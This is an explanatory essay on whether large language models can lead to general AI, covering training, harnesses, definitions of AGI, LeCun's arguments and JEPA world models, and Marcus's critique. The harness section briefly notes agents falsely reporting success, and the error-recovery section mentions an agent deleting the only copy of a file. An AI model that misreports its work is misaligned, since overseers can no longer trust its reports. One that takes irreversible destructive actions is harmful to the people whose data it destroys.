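# Can large language models lead to general AI, and do AI's critics attack a strawman?

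## What an LLM is, and what "cannot lead to general AI" can mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. According to METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, several of the companies that build LLMs have said they intend to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI loosely means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work.

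Some prominent researchers think LLMs will not lead to general AI. They include Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what works). Some of their opponents think they are wrong about LLMs. Others object that the critics describe LLMs as they were several years ago, or that even a sound case against LLMs would show little about AI as a whole.

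The doubts go back to the first models trained on text. Kelsey Piper's article in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, traces the phrase "stochastic parrot" to a time when hardly anyone trained these models further for particular tasks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes how OpenAI then used human ratings to make a model follow instructions and released the result to the public as ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* recounts that Microsoft researchers then announced "sparks" of AGI, and that Marcus answered that such models work on the "fossilized" output of human language and lack a world model (a learned internal model that predicts what will happen next). The investment boom after ChatGPT raised the stakes, because judging LLMs now also meant judging the companies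 selling them. LeCun left Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he called the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, "deluded" about the dangers. When a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, and asked in the subtitle why it wasn't rescuing the market.

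### How developers make a current system

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The splits are based on statistics, not grammar. Many current models also turn images and sound into tokens, so the word "language" in the name is partly outdated.

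Mathematically, the model is a function that maps any finite sequence of tokens to a probability for every token in the vocabulary (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). It uses a design called the Transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts that list based on the tokens before it. For instance, if "baseball" came earlier, the numbers for "bat" shift away from the animal meaning. To produce text, a program draws one token from the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again.

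Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling", and suppose each word is one token. Given "The kettle is", an untidy half-trained model might put a probability of 0.4 on "boiling" and 0.3 on "on", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The text really does go on with "boiling", so the penalty at this point is −log 0.4, or about 0.92 in natural logarithms. Had the model put 0.9 on the right word, the penalty would have been 0.11. At 0.01 it would have been 4.6. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that "boiling" becomes slightly more probable in that position. It does the same for every token in the data. The quantity it tries to make small is the loss:

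L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all positions. If the four words of the kettle sentence had probabilities of 0.05, 0.001, 0.2 and 0.4, the loss would be about 12.4, which is minus the natural logarithm of their product. That product, four in a million, is the probability the model gave to the whole sentence. A lower loss therefore means a higher probability for text that occurs in the data. The formula has no term for truth or helpfulness, but the two sides disagree about how much a model must learn about the world to predict text well.

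A model that has only been through this stage is called a base model, and it does little besides continue text. Piper asked GPT-2, a small, old base model, "who was the president in 1880". It continued the text as though the question came from the middle of a history book, and made up a president who had resigned under fire.

Most companies say little about what they do next. One exception is the K2 Team (2026), a group at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence that published the data, code and intermediate versions of the six models described in *K2-Horizon*. The largest has about 375 billion parameters. Pretraining it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages took most of the computing power. The team used its own software to generate roughly ten trillion tokens of pretraining data for the family, so even this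 stage no longer consists only of imitating human writing. The team then trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with the same next-token objective. In this stage it extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, to 512,000 tokens and added records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

After that, the training signal changes. For reinforcement learning, the K2 team trained five versions of the model, each for a different kind of work, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each version acted in an environment such as a search engine or a sealed-off computer, a verifier scored the outcome, and the training program made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five versions into one and fine-tuned it on demonstrations to close gaps found in testing.

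Unlike pretraining, this training has no reference text for the model to match. It aims to increase the average reward for answers the model itself produces. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list, and three of the model's ten attempts pass the tests. The update raises the probability of the tokens in those three. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) distinguishes two sources of reward. In the older method, a second model, trained on people's comparisons of answers, estimates which answer they would prefer. In the newer one, an automatic checker compares the answer with a known criterion, which works only for verifiable tasks such as a formal proof or a program with tests. Developers have used such training to make "reasoning" models, which write a long run of intermediate tokens before they answer.

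The finished product is still a next-token predictor in the sense that it outputs a probability for each possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning even uses the pretraining loss again, on chosen answers. Piper holds that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from the work done after pretraining. A reader replied under the column that the later stages only shift the predictions and that nearly all the information is in the base model. The K2 team credits pretraining with most of the model's knowledge, which gives that reader some support. But knowledge is different from ability, and the K2 record does not show how much ability the model would have without the later stages. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, thinks the whole argument confuses levels of description. He writes that at the level where an AI predicts tokens, people also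 predict their next sense data.

### Tools, memory and the harness

The model on its own can only output tokens. Everything else a user sees it do depends on a harness, the program that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and carries out its actions. Liu repeats the engineers' formula, agent = model + harness, and describes the basic loop. When the model's output contains a request in a set format, such as one for a literature search, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the end of the context, and the model continues from the longer text. The same loop lets the model edit files or run a proof checker with other tools.

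Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, tries to define the term with four conditions. A harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation during the task, and it must have tools for perceiving and changing something external. It must also choose what enters and leaves the model's context, and have at least one control that works even if the model does not follow instructions, such as a spending limit or an independent check that the work was done. Macedo points out that without such a control, nothing will catch an agent's false report of success.

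Memory is usually part of the harness as well. The harness keeps text files, searchable notes or a database, and copies what seems relevant into the context. An agent can thus look up what it did yesterday, but that work has not changed the model's parameters, so the lesson is lost if the note is missing or badly written. Such a system lacks continual learning, meaning lasting learning from new experience after training has ended. Critics and defenders mostly agree on this description but disagree about how much the lack of continual learning matters.

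### Three meanings of AGI

The best-known definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because AGI's effect on work is a large part of why people care about it. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft have also considered a commercial definition, which would count as AGI any AI that can make $100 billion in profit.

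*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions those reports but rejects the idea, since an iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. The paper defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult both in the range of its thinking and in how well it does each kind. Drawing on a standard theory of human intelligence, it divides cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage. These models are now old, so their scores are more useful for understanding the method than for judging what AI can do today. Marcus is a co-author, as is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and worries far more than LeCun does about AI's dangers.

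The last definition concerns learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize to run tests based on this idea. Its page *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. It calls the economic definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

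The same system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a company trains a system on an enormous archive of clerical, legal, accounting and programming work, until it does most paid jobs better than people and needs no supervision. Suppose also that it retains nothing from one day to the next except through notes its harness keeps, and that its makers must collect a million examples to teach it a new kind of job that a trainee would learn in a week. This system meets OpenAI's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it at most 90%, because they treat external notes and long contexts as workarounds for missing memory, and they say that a system scoring 90% with no memory storage would be functionally impaired. It fails the efficiency definition outright, because it needs so many examples to learn a new job.

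Mismatches can also occur in the other direction. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that a system may match human thinking in areas where no labour market exists, and may displace workers merely because it is cheap. There is a little evidence that the yardsticks disagree in practice. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared rankings of LLMs on Chollet's puzzles with rankings by users' preferences and found that models ranked higher on one did not reliably rank higher on the other. User preference is a poor stand-in for economic value, though, so this is suggestive at most.

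*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all of these definitions as inconsistent, partly because human thinking is itself specialised and so is an odd standard for generality. Chollet would partly agree. His 2019 paper treats generality as a matter of degree, always relative to some range of tasks, and uses human abilities as the reference point because those are the tasks people can meaningfully test. In the dispute over LLMs, this means that "LLMs will never be AGI" and "LLM systems will do most office work" can both be true.

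### Three claims about LLMs

"LLMs cannot lead to AGI" is at least three claims, and people slide between them, sometimes within one interview.

The narrow claim is that training next-token predictors on more text, with more parameters and computing power, will not by itself produce AGI. The scaling laws that made this approach attractive relate a model's loss to its size and data, and they bear most directly on the narrow claim.

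The broad claim, which is much stronger, is that no system with an LLM at its centre will be AGI, whatever is added to it. On this view, adding reinforcement learning, tools, memory and formal proof checkers would not be enough, because the problem lies in the LLM itself.

The detour claim is that work on LLMs contributes little to AGI and may delay it. Chollet said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted the remark again in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in LLMs.

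A person can hold the narrow claim and reject the other two, as Chang (2026) does in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*. Chang accepts LeCun's diagnosis that today's models do only fast, automatic pattern completion, and adds that training on reasoning does not change this. But Chang regards the store of patterns as a necessary part of any AGI, and argues that it needs a layer on top that picks out the relevant patterns, checks how the model uses them, keeps track of earlier commitments and decides when to stop or refuse. Chang therefore concludes that "the path to AGI runs through LLMs, not around them". If Chang is right, the field needs better engineering on top of its current foundations rather than the new foundations that the broad claim would require.

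Because the claims differ, evidence seldom hits all of them at once. Imagine that a lab made pretraining ten times larger and got no improvement. That would be strong support for the narrow claim and almost none for the broad one, since the next gains might come from reinforcement learning or a better harness. Now imagine that a system built from an LLM, heavy reinforcement learning and a good memory turned out to be AGI by everyone's definition. The broad claim would be dead. The narrow claim would survive untouched, and its holders could fairly say that they had never denied this. (The reverse does not work. If a bigger text predictor alone became AGI, the broad claim would fall along with the narrow one, because a bigger LLM is still a system with an LLM at its centre.)

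The detour claim is the hardest to test, because doing so means comparing the actual history with one in which the money and talent went elsewhere. Either the detour claim or the broad claim can be true without the other. If LLM agents helped researchers discover a quite different design that became AGI, the broad claim would be true, but the detour claim could be false because LLMs would have contributed a great deal. The detour claim would be true and the broad claim false if LLM systems became AGI ten years later than another approach would have.

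### Three charges against the critics

The old-model charge is that critics attack a text-only LLM that no leading lab builds any more. Piper makes a version of this charge against writers who call ChatGPT a word-guessing program, arguing that next-token prediction was only the first step in its training.

People who make the risk charge argue that showing LLMs to be limited does not answer concerns about AI in general, because those concerns are about whatever system eventually becomes capable enough to be dangerous, whether or not it is an LLM.

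The complaint about naming is that people who criticise or praise "AI" are talking only about LLMs. They treat a chatbot's failures and successes as facts about AI in general, although the term also covers chess programs, systems that predict protein structures and designs nobody has built yet.

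## LeCun's case: text is too little to learn from

LeCun has made all three claims about LLMs. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he made the narrow claim, ruling out reaching human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". In January 2026 he told the New York Times that LLMs are "not a path to superintelligence or even human-level intelligence". In the same interview, excerpted in New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026), he complained that a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley leaves little room for better ideas.

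LeCun makes three main arguments: an LLM's errors pile up as its answers get longer, text holds too little information about the world, and an LLM can't plan because it can't predict what its actions will do. The argument about errors is weak as he states it. The planning argument is the best, though it has weakened less for robots than for software.

### Errors that pile up

LeCun made the argument about errors in a few short posts in 2023, which a Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, quotes. Think of all possible answers to a question as paths through a tree that branches at every token. Some of the paths are correct answers. Let e be the probability that a newly generated token leaves the correct part of the tree. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

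P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose e is 0.001, so the model picks an acceptable token 99.9% of the time. An answer of 1,000 tokens, or a couple of pages, is then correct about 37% of the time. An answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about 0.005% of the time, or once in 22,000 answers. To be correct half the time at that length, the model would need an e of about 0.00007. LeCun grants that training can make e smaller, but he says it can't eliminate the problem, and that the solution is a model that is not autoregressive, meaning one that doesn't generate each token from the tokens before it. He still held this view in September 2025, when he said at a New York University seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

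The algebra of the error-compounding argument is correct, as Miranda (2026) says in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* before asking whether real systems meet its assumptions. It assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" when he explained the argument to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024, as transcribed in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*.

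Dropping the assumption about repair changes the result most. Suppose that a model which is on track slips with probability e at each step, and that a model which has slipped gets back on track with probability r. In the long run the slips and the recoveries balance, so the share of time the model spends on track is

p = r / (r + e)

With an error rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0.1, the model is on track 0.1/0.11, or about 91%, of the time. The figure is the same after a thousand steps as after a million. Without any recovery, the model would have a 0.004% chance of still being on track after a thousand steps. The result therefore depends heavily on the recovery rate, r. If r is only 0.001, the model is on track 9% of the time. For some mistakes r is zero, such as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file.

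In a 2023 LessWrong discussion of *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, the essayist Gwern considered LeCun's argument refuted because "inner monologue works". A model that writes out its reasoning can notice and correct a wrong intermediate answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another participant then defended LeCun's position better than LeCun had, arguing that a text predictor learns from human writing, but as its own output grows, it drifts into situations that no human text contains and has few examples of how to recover. It should be able to recover from grammatical errors, because the web is full of small slips followed by correct sentences, but scientific papers should be much harder because their authors leave out the mistakes they made along the way.

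That is a good argument about a base model. Reinforcement learning weakens it, because that training also rewards the model for recovering from a bad start. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves about as little room for error as a text can, and a mathematician working with Claude produced one in November 2026.

LLMs still struggle with long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Their accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and they made more mistakes when the context contained their earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering reduced it. So errors are indeed not independent, but here the dependence makes LLMs do worse than LeCun's formula predicts. *LEAD* (2026) found that accuracy still dropped quickly over long chains of simple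 steps when models had no external tools. This drop supports LeCun's worry about long tasks, but the errors were concentrated on a few hard steps, which does not support his use of a single constant e.

The formula also gives reason for optimism. A model that gets 99% of steps right has even odds of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has even odds of finishing about 690. An improvement that barely changes the score on a short test can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

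Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose a replacement for the formula. They distinguish a small number k of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, from the rest, which are nearly determined by grammar and context:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite studies that put the key tokens at roughly 5% to 10% of a text. If 9% of tokens are key, each with an error rate of 0.001, and the others never fail, a 10,000-token answer has about a 41% chance of being correct, compared with 0.005% if every token had that error rate. At 100,000 tokens, 9,000 are key and the chance falls to about 0.01%, so the decay is slower but still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid exponential decay by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, which fits badly with their own evidence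 that the share of key tokens is stable. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens together with the error rates for key and other tokens.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (July 2026) makes a more formal case that errors compound. However, its measure of success doesn't allow later tokens to undo an earlier error, so it assumes the disputed point. LeCun's argument still shows that a system that never checks its work will fail at long tasks, as would a person who wasn't allowed to cross anything out. This is a reason to build checking into the model or its harness, but it gives little support to the broad claim.

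### A child's eyes against the internet

LeCun's best-known argument compares the amount of data in an LLM's training text with the amount a small child takes in through sight. He multiplies the hours a four-year-old has been awake, about 16,000, by the data rate of the optic nerve. He compares the result with the number of tokens in a training set times the bytes needed to store each. His figures have changed over time. The older ones come from the Fridman interview, and the newer ones from IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from the end of November.

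| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 TB | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60–90 TB |
| Child's vision by age four | 16,000 hours × 20 MB/s ≈ 1,150 TB | 16,000 hours × 2 MB/s ≈ 115 TB |
| Child's lead | more than 50 to 1 | less than 2 to 1 |

In LeCun's 2024 comparison, a child took in far more data than a language model was trained on. He now puts both totals near 100 TB. Most of the change comes from his estimate of the optic nerve's data rate, which he has lowered from 20 MB per second to about 2 MB per second. The compiler of the Fridman highlights checked the original figure at the time and found the lower estimate.

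LeCun concludes from both versions that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. With the newer numbers, there is about as much text as visual data, so the argument has to rest on what the text leaves out. LeCun says babies learn about gravity, inertia and the difference between living and lifeless things mostly by watching, before they can talk. People seldom write such things down because they can assume others already know them. An LLM is therefore trained on descriptions by people who share an experience it lacks.

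One reply is that LeCun's byte count overstates how much information a child receives. By his method, a child who stares at the ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, yet learns almost nothing. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as what reached it a moment before, whereas writers have already left out most of what is redundant. The compiler of the highlights thinks the child probably receives orders of magnitude less information than LeCun's figure suggests. This is right, but if the child learned about objects, places and people from far less information than an LLM gets, then the LLM is a far less efficient learner. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, that is a more serious problem for LLMs than a shortage of data.

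Another reply is that children born blind get none of those 115 TB of visual data and still grow up intelligent. LeCun can partly answer this. He told Fridman that touch has a bandwidth similar to vision's, that hearing has a little less, and that the reality a mind is grounded in could be simulated. Blind children show that intelligence can develop without sight, but because they still touch, hear and move about in the world, they don't show that a mind can do without a world to act in.

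Another objection is that LeCun's argument is aimed at older models. Leading models now train on images and video as well as text, so an argument against "just training on text" doesn't apply to them unless LeCun can explain why the extra data doesn't help. He says the problem is how the models learn from that data.

### Why LeCun thinks planning needs a world model

In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. Such a system can plan by predicting the results of different actions before choosing one. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) quotes him complaining that everyone is building agents while "almost none of those systems" can predict the outcome of what they do. He considers acting without such predictions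 bad and possibly dangerous.

He also thinks planning has to happen at several levels at once. His standard example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. At the top level, the plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means going down to the street and hailing a taxi, and getting to the street means standing up and walking to the lift. Nobody could plan the whole trip as a sequence of muscle movements, millisecond by millisecond, partly because nobody knows in advance how long the taxi will take. In 2024 LeCun said no one knew how to train a system to learn these levels for itself.

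He also had a more technical complaint at the time, that an LLM can't think longer about a harder question because it spends a fixed amount of computation on each token. But by his own account the total computation is proportional to the number of tokens, and reasoning models take advantage of this by writing more tokens for harder questions. A model that writes 50,000 tokens before answering a hard question and 50 before an easy one spends roughly a thousand times as much computation on the hard one. LeCun wanted systems to search for an answer among abstract representations and only then put it into words. Reasoning models search in words, which may be wasteful, but they have made a lot of progress in programming and mathematics this way. His remark to the New York Times that LLMs "absolutely cannot" plan is too strong for that kind of work.

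LeCun accepts that LLMs are good at code and mathematics. He attributes this to how predictable the sequences are, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which relays a Korea Herald report of his October talk in Seoul. As evidence of a deeper gap, he points out that no robot can do a new household task without training for it, and that there are no level-5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. Yet a teenager learns to drive in some hours of practice (he told Fridman 20), and a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher at the first attempt.

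This comparison is fair up to a point. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen, which is level 4. The teenager has also had some 17 years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson, though LeCun would say that this is his point. But the lack of fully self-driving cars and similarly capable robots counts against every method anyone has tried, and most of the engineering in self-driving cars was never based on chatbots. It shows that AI as a whole lacks something, but showing that an LLM can't be part of the remedy takes a further argument.

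### How JEPA predicts and plans

LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), grew out of failed attempts at video prediction. He told Fridman that he and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying to train models to predict the next frames of a video, hoping the models would learn how the world works. Predicting text is manageable because the vocabulary is finite, but there is no finite list of possible next frames. If a camera pans across a room, no model can predict what painting will come into view or how the carpet is woven, and a model that must predict every pixel wastes capacity on such details.

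A JEPA predicts a summary of the next frame instead. An encoder E turns each observation into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A predictor P takes the current embedding and an action and outputs a guess at the next embedding. The training loss, in the form that *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives for a robot, is

L = ‖P(E(oₖ), g(aₖ)) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

Here oₖ is what the robot observes at step k, aₖ is the action it takes, and g converts the action into a form the predictor can read. The first part of the loss measures how far the prediction is from the embedding of what the robot observes next. Nothing in the formula requires the embedding to represent the carpet, so the encoder can leave it out.

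The last term keeps the model from minimising the first in a useless way. If the encoder gives every observation the same embedding, the predictor is always right and the first term is zero. Researchers call this collapse. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to driving, describes how regularisers like R prevent it by making the embeddings carry as much information as possible. The weight λ sets how much R counts in the total loss.

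To plan, the system needs a picture of the finished task, say a cup on a shelf. The encoder turns the picture into a goal embedding z_g. The planner then looks for the sequence of H actions whose predicted result comes nearest to it:

a* = arg min ‖ẑₜ₊ₕ(a) − z_g‖, with h = H

The planner generates many random sequences of movements, and the predictor estimates where each would lead. The planner keeps the sequences that end nearest the goal, generates new ones like them, and repeats this a few times. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, looks again, and plans again. Predicting outcomes without generating pixels saves a lot of time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that one such system takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for planning with generated video.

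Some theory also supports LeCun. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) relates pretraining error to the quality of the resulting plans. In its experiments, predicting embeddings held up better than predicting raw observations when the observations were unpredictable, which fits the carpet example.

But the predictor looks several steps ahead by using its own predictions as input. This is autoregressive generation, which LeCun says dooms LLMs, and the errors do accumulate. Researchers deal with them much as LLM developers do, by training the model on its own output and letting the robot check its plan against the world after acting.

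### What JEPA systems have done

The best-known results come from V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun was still there. According to the paper's summary, reprinted on Language Log, the team trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model scored 77.3% on a test of recognising actions in short clips. It also used robot arms to pick up objects and put them down in two laboratories where the team had collected no data. It answered questions about videos well too, but only after the team connected it to an LLM.

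Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, went much further in October. The team, mostly at Meta, kept an existing video encoder fixed and trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They tested these predictors on a real robot arm, using only a picture to specify the goal. For reference, they also ran two models that take written instructions.

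| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues caution against using these results to rank the models, because the models were trained differently and receive their goals in different ways. They suspect that the text-driven models did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training data. Still, a 27% success rate at moving an object from one place to another falls far short of the ten-year-old's ability to load a dishwasher.

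Most of the paper is about scale, which is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of LeCun as an opponent of scaling. The prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training computation grows, and Zholus and colleagues could forecast the error of their two largest models from the smaller ones. Models could steer the arm to a position after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, get round an obstacle after about 10²¹, and push an object towards a target only after about 10²². But scale was not enough by itself. On the obstacle task, small models often beat large ones until the team changed the last phase of training so that the models predicted ten steps ahead from their own output, instead of two. The fitted curves also suggest that the models are already close to the best they can do with the present data and training recipe.

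LeCun's own company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), has shown less. It raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said that it was in a "research and building phase" and not talking about products in public. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that the company has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors with partners. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that such silence may be meant to keep competitors off. It also prevents outsiders from judging the results, though this is not a failing in a company less than a year old. LeCun also continues his academic work. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes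 a model he co-authored that adjusts during planning when, for instance, an object turns out lighter than expected.

### Was text the problem after all?

The most interesting work from AMI Labs is a paper on text, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026). It starts from earlier researchers' observation that language models and vision models represent the world more similarly as they grow, even though the former are trained only on text and the latter only on images.

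The usual measure of this uses captioned pictures. For each picture, it takes the ten other pictures that a vision model places nearest to it and the ten captions that a text model places nearest to its caption, then counts how many of those captions belong to those pictures. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text-only JEPA with 109 million parameters to give similar embeddings to pairs of texts about the same scene. It scored 0.184, while the best LLM they tested, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154 despite being about 660 times larger. On the same body of text, their method needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction to reach the same score.

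*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) quotes one AI influencer's reaction: "LeCun was right." LeCun may have been right about next-token prediction, at least where the aim is this kind of similarity to vision models. But the result counts against the claim that text is too little to learn from, because the small model learned from text and matched the vision models better than any of the LLMs did. The text evidently contained more about the visible world than the LLMs were getting out of it, so some of the blame belongs to the training task rather than the data.

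The pairing does give the model some outside help, because knowing that two texts describe the same picture is already knowledge about pictures. A follow-up, *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), partly removes that help by searching for suitable pairs automatically. A model of the same size trained on Wikipedia outperformed every LLM tested, up to 284 billion parameters. However, the search chose its pairs by how well the resulting models aligned.

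Neither result is about broad intelligence. A score of 0.184 means fewer than two neighbours in ten agree. A small encoder that arranges captions well can't write a program or prove a theorem. Balestriero and LeCun also say their theory does not cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, the kind LeCun wants for planning.

### What counts as a world model

If a world model is whatever lets a system foresee the effects of its actions, LLMs may already have one to some degree. The growing resemblance between language and vision models suggests that LLMs pick up some of the world's structure from text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that rotating one model's representations roughly aligns them with the other's.

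Other evidence shows how patchy that structure can be. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The model gave sensible routes between places but did badly when it had to make a detour. A detour is a good test because a system can produce ordinary routes by recombining familiar ones, but needs something like a map to get around a closed street. In a similar case from the 2023 LessWrong discussion, GPT-4 played legal and decent chess for about thirty moves, then lost track of where the rooks and the king stood. Both cases show that a model can predict well without a complete picture of the situation, but they involve old models, so they don't show how complete a current model's picture is.

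Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the term "world model" itself. According to 蒋, she thinks it has become a label for everything present AI lacks, and that researchers have not settled what such a model should represent or whether it would bring general intelligence. Existing products support her view. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a "world model" that generates images, video and 3D scenes, is autoregressive and was trained partly on text, which is nearly everything LeCun tells people to avoid. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also called a "world model", makes virtual places to walk around in. Neither is what LeCun means by the term, which is a planning device inside an agent.

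Even among researchers who do mean that, the choice between pixels and abstractions is open. According to the article 蒋 adapts, Danijar Hafner, who led the work on DeepMind's Dreamer 4, considers the case for removing so much detail unproven. Dreamer 4 learns from recordings of the game Minecraft with the pixels left in, though it makes its predictions in an abstract space. By practising inside its own model, it learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a world it has not seen before. Randall Balestriero, LeCun's co-author, concedes that the biggest unknown for JEPA is how to tell whether the abstractions a model has learned are the useful ones. LeCun regards a world model as an essential part of an intelligent system, but only one of several. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that making such models larger will be enough, because people also reason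 about causes at many levels and about what is in other people's minds.

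## Marcus's case: neural networks fail outside familiar examples

Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise well to inputs that resemble their training examples and badly to others, because they do not reliably learn abstract rules. He blames neural networks themselves for what LLMs lack, whereas LeCun blames the training data and the training task. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) doubted that even pictures would give GPT-2 a proper model of the world. If he is right, LeCun's JEPA, which is also a neural network, has the same fault as LLMs.

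### A network that can't copy a 1

Marcus's standard illustration is a small network that reads a binary number and has to output the same number. He trained such networks only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. They then copied new even numbers correctly, but not odd ones:

| Input | A person's answer | The network's typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
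| 1001 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network has a separate output unit for each digit, and training adjusts the connections into each unit separately. The right answer for the last unit is 0 in every training example, so training pushes its output towards 0 whatever the input. What the other units learn about copying doesn't carry over to the last one. Marcus found that adding layers or making them larger didn't change this result.

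A programmer would write f(x) = x. The program binds the variable x to a value, such as 1111, and the operation works the same way for every value, including ones nobody has tried. Marcus thinks people have something similar. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old babies who had heard syllables in an ABB pattern, such as "la ta ta", could recognise the pattern in new syllables.

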